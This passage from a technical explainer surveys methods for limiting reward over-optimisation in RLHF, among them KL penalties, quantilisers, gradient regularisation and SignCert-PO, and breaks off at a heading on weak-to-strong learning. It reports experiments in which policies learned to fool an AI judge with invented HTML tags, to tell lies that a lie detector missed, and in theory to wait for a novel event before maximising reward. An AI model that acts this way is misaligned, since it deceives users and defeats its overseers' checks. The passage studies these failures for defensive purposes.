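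If 1% of the reference model's answers are deceptive, the same quantiliser would deceive 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 2.3 nats could deceive 64% of the time, because the limit applies to the average log ratio and so allows one kind of answer to become much more than ten times as likely. Best-of-$n$ selection has a cap like the quantiliser's, since it makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely.

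The cap is harder to maintain over a series of decisions. Choosing from the top 10% at each of ten steps could multiply the expected cost by up to $10^{10}$. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

### When the reward's errors are occasionally enormous

A limit on average divergence can fail much more severely than in the 64% example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether scores are *heavy-tailed*, which means the chance of a score above $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ for $t>0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

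One theorem assumes that the proxy scores of the reference model's answers have a heavy tail and a finite mean. Under these assumptions, for any target score, however high, and any divergence limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

To see why, suppose that the reference model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred and otherwise copy the reference model. This would add about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead produced scores above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the average would rise by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. When the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the policy can't gain this much with so little divergence. Making scores above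 1,000 appear once in a hundred answers would add about 10 to the average, but the divergence would be almost 10 nats.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can be only slightly better than it, so the enormous score is nearly all error. The formula for the best policy is also undefined, because $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

The version of the theorem for language models assumes that each new word simply extends the text and that the score depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary chat training. It makes no assumption about how error and quality are related, but it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed $\beta$ would more often make both score and divergence grow, in which case quality could also improve. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once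 rare exploits provide most of the score, the policy can most easily stay on target by giving up quality in its other answers.

The team also proves that lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises expected quality without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the proxy score varies continuously. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In one of the team's counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but the error varies only for answers with quality between −1 and 1. The very highest scores then nearly all belong to these middling answers with a large error, so selecting for high scores does not improve quality.

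To find out which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search found some high-scoring strings, but the chat model was so unlikely to write them that producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Scores for random strings didn't clearly show whether the larger model was light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Still, these reward models look light-tailed, so the falling gold scores that Gao's team measured probably come more from errors that depend on quality.

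Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. A cap suits rewards for chat answers better than rewards for share trading, where rare, enormous gains and losses are real and a cap would train the policy to ignore them.

### Which divergence to penalise

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a penalty must measure to guarantee that the true reward does not fall. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They also assume that the trained policy does nothing to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Let $G$ and $\tilde G$ be the policy's gains over the reference in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. They prove that

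$$G\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where the $\chi^2$ divergence is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more probable it has become, minus 1.

Suppose the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The result is attractive because developers can measure everything in it except the correlation, which they can estimate by having a better judge score a sample of the reference model's answers.

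The $\chi^2$ divergence also penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For a policy that always deceives, the $\chi^2$ divergence is 99 if the reference model deceives once in 100 answers and 9,999 if it deceives once in 10,000, while the KL divergence only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. But the correlation between the proxy and the true reward can hide the errors that matter most. In the two-answer example, the proxy is higher for deception and the true reward is higher for honesty, so the correlation is negative and the theorem does not apply. If the answers also varied in clarity and accuracy, the overall correlation could be strongly positive while the overseer still rewarded every deceptive answer.

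The team's other recommendation is for tasks with many steps. A standard KL penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, but small changes in choices can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulator of insulin treatment with a reward that overvalued saving money, one policy's choices stayed close to the reference policy's, usually giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They estimate this difference with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

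The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty weight. In the chat task, a larger reward model's score served as the true reward, and the two kinds of comparison are the same because each answer counts as one decision.

| Penalty | Chat | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
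| None | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL on choices | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| $\chi^2$ on choices | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| KL on occupancy | – | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 |
| $\chi^2$ on occupancy | – | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |

All of these penalties worked far better than no penalty. In insulin treatment, penalising occupancy worked much better than penalising choices, which did no better than leaving the reference policy unchanged. The case for $\chi^2$ in chat is weaker, because its lead over KL was only 0.13 and the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which developers don't have outside experiments.

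### When the trusted model is only an imitation

All these guarantees depend on the reference model being trustworthy. For a language model, the reference is usually a predictor of what people would write, and it may assign some probability to things those people would never do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with the observation that a policy can be close to an imitation of a trusted person but far from the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitation presses it 1% of the time because it has too little evidence to rule out that the person would. The imitation is close to the person, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. A policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person.

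Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter ones. One such explanation is that the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then does whatever maximises the reward. This explanation makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the event happens, so no data from before then can count against it. If it takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, the imitator gives it roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats. For a hundred extra bits, that is at most about 69 nats over the policy's whole lifetime, however safe the person was.

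The bound is tight only if both the event and the reward are easy to describe. It is alarming only if the policy can also find a plan with near-maximum reward and such plans are dangerous. Extra training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. The team proves that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

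No one trains an ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They trained a policy with a KL penalty towards Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They found that Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviour a very low probability and that the policy exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which avoids the problem in theory, but no one has a practical version to test.

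### The penalty and the gold score

The theorems describe what a penalty could allow, and Gao and colleagues tested what it does in an ordinary run. They varied the penalty's weight, $\beta$, while training a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size. At any given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was not measurably better. The gold score depended only on the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ just made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence.

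The derivation above explains the higher proxy score, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy score possible at its divergence. Here the extra proxy score brought no increase in the gold judge's score. The team was cautious about this finding because they had seen signs that it depends on the training algorithm's settings. Their algorithm also limited how far the policy could move from its own recent versions, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

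If the result holds generally, a KL penalty has no advantage over early stopping when a gold score is available. It is still useful without one, because the developer can set the limit in advance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not fix the proxy.

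### Training with a lie detector

In Gao's experiment the overseer was right by definition. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built an overseer with a consistent blind spot in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector that flags likely lies from a language model's internal activity.

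The detector then helped label the rest. The experiment simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie when they don't recognise it, and expensive labellers, who review whatever the detector flags. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. These values determined which answer the simulated labellers were likely to prefer.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the preferred answers and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. They then trained the policy further with either GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimisation). GRPO, described earlier, has the policy write new answers and scores them with a reward model, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without new answers. GPT-4o classified the final answers as deceptive or not, and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. The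 table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

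Against a detector that catches 57% of lies, a random lie receives an average reward of 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. Random lying scores better than honesty only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The GRPO policies must therefore have learned to produce the kind of lies that the detector missed. GRPO gave them far more opportunity to find such lies than DPO's fixed pairs did, because under GRPO the policy writes many answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. Training the reward model on the exact reward values, to simulate a more capable one, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate.

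Most of these runs used $\beta=0.1$. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies if $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When the detector caught about 90%, $\beta$ mattered much less, apparently because too few missed lies remained for the reward model to learn from. Varying $\beta$ made no significant difference to DPO.

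The penalty produced honesty here because the reference model was mostly honest. Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, although the original model still deceived on 22% of these prompts, typically where the background told it to lie or the lie was harmless. The fine-tuned reference model didn't learn to lie at a substantial rate, even when the labels often rewarded lies. If it had lied often, the same penalty would have kept the policy close to that dishonest behaviour. Cundy and Gleave warn that results may differ for a starting model without chat training.

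The experiment used only one dataset, with simulated labellers, and the lie detector was trained on the same kind of examples that it was later used to label. Results for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. The dataset also has no measure of how helpful an answer is, so the experiment can't show how much the higher values of $\beta$ reduce quality.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

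The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so a setting from another project is at most a starting point. The right value also depends on how reliable the reward is, which is why Coste's conservative ensembles of reward models needed a much weaker penalty than a single reward model.

Developers who know of a particular weakness in the overseer can work out a minimum. Suppose that the reference model shows a bad behaviour at rate $p$, the developers will accept a rate of up to $p'$, and the overseer overrates the behaviour by $\Delta r$ compared with otherwise equal answers. The solution above then requires

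$$\beta\;\geq\;\frac{\Delta r}{\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, $p'$ is 5% and $\Delta r$ is 1, then $\beta$ must be at least 0.61. Estimating $p$ takes a fair number of samples, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers still has a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 samples.

The same calculation shows how staying close to the reference model limits capability. Suppose that the reference model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts and that a correct solution earns 1 point more reward than an incorrect one. At $\beta=0.61$, the best policy solves it 5% of the time. To reach 95%, $\beta$ has to fall to 0.13. At that setting, a deceptive answer with the same starting rate and reward advantage also reaches 95%, so only a better reward can separate the two.

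This drawback is one reason why some developers leave the penalty out when training models to reason. The Wasserstein paper mentions that training without it has succeeded when rules, such as a check of the final answer, determine the reward. Even then, keeping the model close to its starting point can protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Lambert's book describes experiments in which a model's divergence from its starting point closely predicted how much it forgot about earlier tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$).

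When no one knows the overseer's weaknesses in advance, developers can run a few short trainings with widely spaced values of $\beta$ and plot the gold score against the divergence. If the curves coincide, as Gao's did, one run with a weak penalty is enough to find the divergence at which the gold score peaks. Developers can then keep later runs near that divergence with a controller that adjusts $\beta$ during training, as in *ClaHF* (2026). Given Kwa's argument about fixed targets, it is sensible to cap the reward when using this method. Developers can also lower $\beta$ in stages. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this did notably better than a fixed value, although replacing the reference model between stages worked better still.

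If $\beta$ is too high, the divergence stays close to zero and neither score changes much. If it is too low, the divergence keeps growing and the policy over-optimises. Over-optimisation may also be visible in the answers, without a gold score. Typical signs listed in Lambert's book are repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters, and in the lie-detector experiment the answers became formulaic at the lowest values of $\beta$. Fluent answers are weaker evidence that $\beta$ is high enough. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the policy trained at the default value of 0.1 still deceived in 93% of its answers.

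## Alternatives to the KL penalty

A KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, and the right strength for it depends on errors in the reward that developers may not have found. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

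Several newer methods estimate where the reward is unreliable and steer the policy away from those regions, regardless of their distance from the reference model.

### Steep rewards as a warning sign

In the gradient paper, Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that two answers with nearly the same meaning should be about equally good. If a reward model scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them. An AI judge might, for example, give high marks to a wrong answer only when it has a particular format. A policy that exploits such an error is on a narrow peak of reward, where a slight change to its weights loses much of that reward. On a broad plateau, a similar change loses little.

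*Gradient regularisation* penalises steep slopes in this landscape. The argument for it is that the penalty steers training towards flat regions of the policy's weights, where small changes to the policy's answers make little difference to the reward. A reward model that seldom gives very different scores to similar answers avoids one kind of mistake.

The team proves a bound for the last step. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the policy's answers lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in proxy score by more than $K$. Assume that the true rewards of answers this close differ by at most $L\delta$, which is less than $K$. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

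$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P.$$

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and one pair in ten of this kind, the excess is at least 0.013. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing, but the actual excess could be larger.

The bound shows that a steep reward is wrong somewhere, but a flat reward can be wrong too. A reward model that had learned the gullible rater's rule would give high scores to all answers that agree with the user, however they were worded, so the reward would be flat around a policy that always agreed. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such mistakes. Their proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model chooses from a list of tokens. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments.

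In one of these, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the team measured steepness as the largest fall in reward over 32 small random changes to the weights. When the gradient shrank during training, the steepness and the reward model's loss on the policy's latest answers also fell.

### Computing the penalty

Training maximises

$$J(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy score of a policy with weights $\phi$, $\nabla J$ is its gradient, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the second term exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model, so the method estimates the result from two ordinary gradients.

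It first computes the gradient $g_1$ of the loss $-J$ at the current weights. It then shifts the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, with $\varepsilon=0.001$, computes a second gradient $g_2$ there, restores the original weights, and updates them using

$$g_1+\gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The correction is zero if the slope is the same at both points. If the slope changes quickly between them, the correction is large and turns the update towards flatter regions.

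In principle, the shifted policy should write new answers for the second gradient. The team reuses the old ones, which takes less computation and gave a higher best win rate in a small test (58.4%, against 53.0% with new answers). In the team's runs on competition maths problems, the second gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was negligible next to the 7.4 seconds spent writing the answers.

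### Moving the reference model

A related method keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. The policy stays close to a recent version of itself, though it can end up far from the original. ProRL, a method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, introduced these *reference resets* in 2025 to stop the KL term from outweighing the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help for a different reason. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient keeps shrinking, so the next round starts from a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with resets every 200 steps. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model both to label the training pairs and to measure how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

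| Policy | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The KL formula alone can't explain these gains. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ completed rounds with resets lead to the same best policy as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the experiment, resets and this weaker penalty reached similar proxy scores, but resets reached a much higher gold score, and no fixed value of $\beta$ matched them.

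Repeated resets can gradually remove the protection that developers expect from the original model's honesty, even though each round looks cautious. In the earlier example of a reference model that deceives in 1% of its answers, a penalty of $\beta=1$ keeps deception down to 2.7%. By the same formula, ten completed rounds with resets have the same optimum as $\beta=0.1$, at which 99.6% of answers are deceptive.

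### Results with weak and strong reward models

The team then tested gradient regularisation without a KL penalty on the AlpacaFarm set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference answers after early stopping.

| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
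| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The team ran the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training a new reward model each time. In two of the runs, gradient regularisation scored highest (28.3% and 29.2%), ahead of the KL penalty (25.1% and 27.6%) and resets (22.3% and 27.1%). In the third, which had the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better (42.4%) than gradient regularisation (40.2%) and the KL penalty (38.5%). The team attributes this to a strong reward model leaving less to exploit.

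Ackermann and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when the reward model is weak. The comparison with resets supports this, but the method's lead over the KL penalty was 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points in the three runs, which is too little variation to show a trend.

The comparison seems fair. For each of the two smaller policies, the team lists five values for the strength of the KL penalty and three for gradient regularisation. For the largest policy, it lists two for the KL penalty and one for gradient regularisation. These lists may be incomplete, since the team's best reported $\gamma$ for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.03, isn't among the three values listed. The largest gain, 6.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter policy, comes from a single run. Because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, these experiments can't show what happens when the overseer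 is consistently wrong.

### Tests with rules and AI judges

Maths problems provide a better gold score because their correct answers are known. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, using either fixed rules or an AI judge. The rules gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, replaced the correctness rule. It received the correct answer along with the policy's answer and gave a mark from 1 to 5.

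| Reward | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rules and no penalty, the smaller policy concentrated on the easy formatting points. Gradient regularisation led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

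The AI judge was much easier to exploit. Without a penalty, policies learned to fool it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The gradient grew sharply as the hacking began, so developers could also use it to detect hacking. Gradient regularisation prevented most of the damage, but the policies it trained with the judge were still 15 and 8 points less accurate than those it trained with rules. The overseer itself made the errors in this test, but they were the kind of odd, narrow errors that the method is designed to avoid.

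The comparison with the KL penalty is weaker in these maths runs because the team used only one value each for $\beta$ and $\gamma$, without tuning them. The team also tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty, but lists only one for the KL penalty. A better $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the team compared gradient regularisation only with training without a penalty. Gradient regularisation raised final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on questions that the original model got right 20–40% of the time fell from 39.0% at step 250 to 37.6% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest questions rose slightly. The team thinks the policy was being optimised for easy questions at the expense of hard ones. But accuracy also fell on fairly easy questions, from 76.2% to 73.9%, so general instability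 explains the results about as well.

Using a stronger judge can work as well as regularisation. In one comparison, a policy trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation did as well as one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no gradient regularisation. The runs took 84 and 88 minutes respectively.

### Doubting individual scores

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for unreliable reward model scores one answer at a time. Because GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, an error in the reward model does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average.

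The method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward head would have to change to move an answer across that line. Let $A_j$ be answer $j$'s score minus the group average, $h_j$ its final hidden state, and $\bar h$ the group's average hidden state. The smallest change that reverses the sign has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Training then multiplies each $A_j$ by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, which is negative if $\Delta_j<\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.6$, an answer that scores 1 point above average at a distance of 1 from $\bar h$ keeps 0.4 of its advantage. An answer that scores 2 points above average at a distance of 4 ends up with an advantage of −0.4, so training makes it less probable despite its higher score. Developers set $\epsilon$ by choosing $q$, the share of each batch whose advantages should change sign.

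Ono and colleagues compared this to ordinary GRPO training with a KL penalty, among other methods. They also found no public code for behaviour-supported regularisation, an earlier method from another group, so they wrote their own version. The win rates are against reference answers.

| Task and policy | Before training | KL penalty | Behaviour-supported | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
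| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

The 39-point lead over the KL penalty in the first row is much less impressive than it looks. The KL-penalised policy reached 55.8% during training before it declined, so early stopping would have recovered most of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues got 62.2% from a KL penalty on the same task, with the same model and gold judge. They had 2.4 times as many comparisons, which probably accounts for part of the gap, but they also searched values of $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.08, whereas Ono and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1.

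For the 2.8- and 3-billion-parameter policies, the team didn't tune the KL penalty but considered six values of $q$ for its own method. It also chose the settings by their gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the best results are somewhat inflated. On the first task, the win rate was 20.3% with $q=0.1$ and 60.0% with $q=0.4$, and a developer without a gold score would have no reliable way to choose between them.

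The result depends less on the choice of judge. When the judge was Gemma 3, a model from a different family that had no part in training, win rates were lower but the methods ranked in the same order.

SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.001$, the gold score collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used. The method helped most when comparisons were scarce. When the 1-billion-parameter reward model had so many comparisons that it overfitted, SignCert-PO did worse than ordinary GRPO at every value of $q$, with win rates of 43–56% compared with 64%. Part of the benefit also has a simpler explanation than the theory suggests, because a version that ignored the hidden states and discounted only scores close to the average reached 54.3% on the first task.

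Three of the people behind SignCert-PO also worked on gradient regularisation, but they did not test the two methods against each other.

### Staying within the preference data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed behaviour-supported regularisation, the earlier method in Ono's comparison, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They argue that limiting distance from the reference model puts the boundary in the wrong place. The reward model is accurate on text like its training data, and the region of such text can extend far from the reference model in some directions and hardly at all in others.

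The method's reward model keeps its word-predicting layer, as GRM does, and trains it on the answers in the preference data to estimate how likely each token would be in those answers. During reinforcement learning, a second network predicts the reward still to come at each point in an answer. If the policy chooses a token that, by this estimate, the preference data would not contain, the method sets the predicted reward to the lowest possible value, which teaches the policy to avoid the token. Other tokens carry no penalty, however much the policy raises their probability. Under a KL penalty, a policy that raised a token's probability from 1% to 90% would be penalised for 4.5 nats each time it used the token.

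The team checked whether the reward model is less reliable on answers that contain unsupported tokens. In comparisons with the starting policy's answers, it agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time when answers contained only supported tokens and 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported ones.

Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data and scored the results. Their method reached a higher gold score than PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) with or without a KL penalty, PPO with a cap on the proxy score, and two kinds of ensemble. At every strength of the KL penalty they tried, the gold score began to fall at a smaller divergence than with their method.

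In an outside test, Ono and colleagues' version of the method clearly beat the KL penalty in the first two rows of the table but did much worse in the next two. Its small leads on the two instruction policies are within the variation between runs, and it left both policies worse than before training. The method's advantage doesn't seem to carry over reliably, although a re-implementation can miss important details and four of the six results come from a single run.

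The method also does not protect against errors in the preference data. A reference model that deceives in 1% of its answers does so in ordinary words. If similar answers appear in the preference data, the policy can learn to deceive in every answer without choosing an unsupported token.

### Measuring distance in the reward model's own terms

The team behind InfoRM draws the boundary in that reward model's compressed representation. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the policy's reward becomes

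$$r(y)-\gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ is the representation of answer $y$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's answers. The square root is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to normal variation. If one feature normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 and another, unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 5 adds a distance of 1 in the first but 10 in the second.

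A policy can therefore reword its answers freely as long as the representation stays about the same, whereas a KL term would penalise the new wording. The following results all use a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, InfoRM as the reward model and GPT-4 as the judge. Ties make up the rest.

| Test | Wins and losses against a KL penalty | Wins and losses against no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 57.0% and 13.0% | 28.2% and 24.2% |
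| AlpacaFarm | 40.6% and 18.6% | 28.6% and 27.6% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 30.0% and 24.2% | 39.2% and 16.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.5% and 27.3% | 41.3% and 18.1% |

The first two tests mainly measure helpfulness, and on them the constraint added little to InfoRM alone. It did much better than the KL penalty there because it avoided the damage that the penalty did. On the two harmlessness tests, the constraint clearly improved on no penalty and was slightly ahead of the KL penalty. Mistral and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. A KL penalty that was too strong for helpfulness would produce much the same pattern, so the results don't prove that a penalty with a well-chosen $\beta$ would do worse than the constraint by as much. The policies learned from human preference data, which makes the experiment more realistic than those in which the gold judge supplied the labels.

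### An ordinary supervised loss as a defence

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, as long as the rejected one falls further. Developers can counter this by adding a supervised loss, which grows as the preferred answer becomes less probable:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\right].$$

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that this extra term is equivalent to training against a pessimistic reward. They imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function to make the policy's answers score badly compared with a set of baseline answers, but who is penalised for any failure to explain the raters' choices.

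For any reward the opponent picks, the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the opponent's objective cancels $Z$ and leaves the DPO loss plus a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the baseline answers. If the baseline answers are the preferred ones in the dataset, this term is the supervised loss. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, adding this term improved on plain DPO.

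The derivation starts from a KL penalty, so the supervised loss supplements that penalty. The supervised loss also keeps the policy close to whatever raters preferred, including answers that flattered them. OpenAI had used a related term in 2022, training on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning to keep scores on language benchmarks from falling.

### When to replace the KL penalty

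Gradient regularisation is the most plausible replacement for the KL penalty when an AI judge or a weak reward model provides the reward and the policy has to move far from its starting point. It adds little overhead, needs no access to the reward model's internals, and has outperformed the KL penalty with three kinds of reward. But those results come from its inventors and from policies with at most 3 billion parameters, so a developer with a larger model should run both methods. Resets suit a long run with an accurate reward model, as long as nobody is relying on the original model to keep the policy honest.

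The choice among the other methods depends more on what the developer already has. SignCert-PO works with a third-party reward model whose training data is unavailable. It is worth trying in addition to a KL penalty when comparisons are scarce and a gold score is available for choosing $q$. Developers who already use InfoRM can add its constraint if a KL penalty is making their policy less helpful. Behaviour-supported regularisation requires a specially trained reward model and has had uneven results elsewhere, so it needs to be tested against a tuned KL penalty first. The supervised loss is easy to add to DPO.

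The KL penalty is still the better choice if the main worry is a systematic error that the reference model seldom makes. In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, a strong enough penalty kept the policy honest even when the detector missed about 30% of lies. The alternatives might not penalise fluent lies that a detector consistently misses, because such lies need not be steep, unusual or far from the preference data. A developer could combine a weak KL penalty with gradient regularisation to cover both kinds of error, but Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation only without a KL penalty.

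## Learning from a weaker overseer without copying its errors

Most of the defences described so far work best when someone can judge at least a sample of answers better than the overseer does, but on some tasks nobody can. For example, a person may have to decide whether a long program is safe to run when the model that wrote it understands it far better. Keeping that model close to a trusted one does not help much, because the developers want it to use knowledge that the overseer lacks.

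### The weak-to-strong experiment

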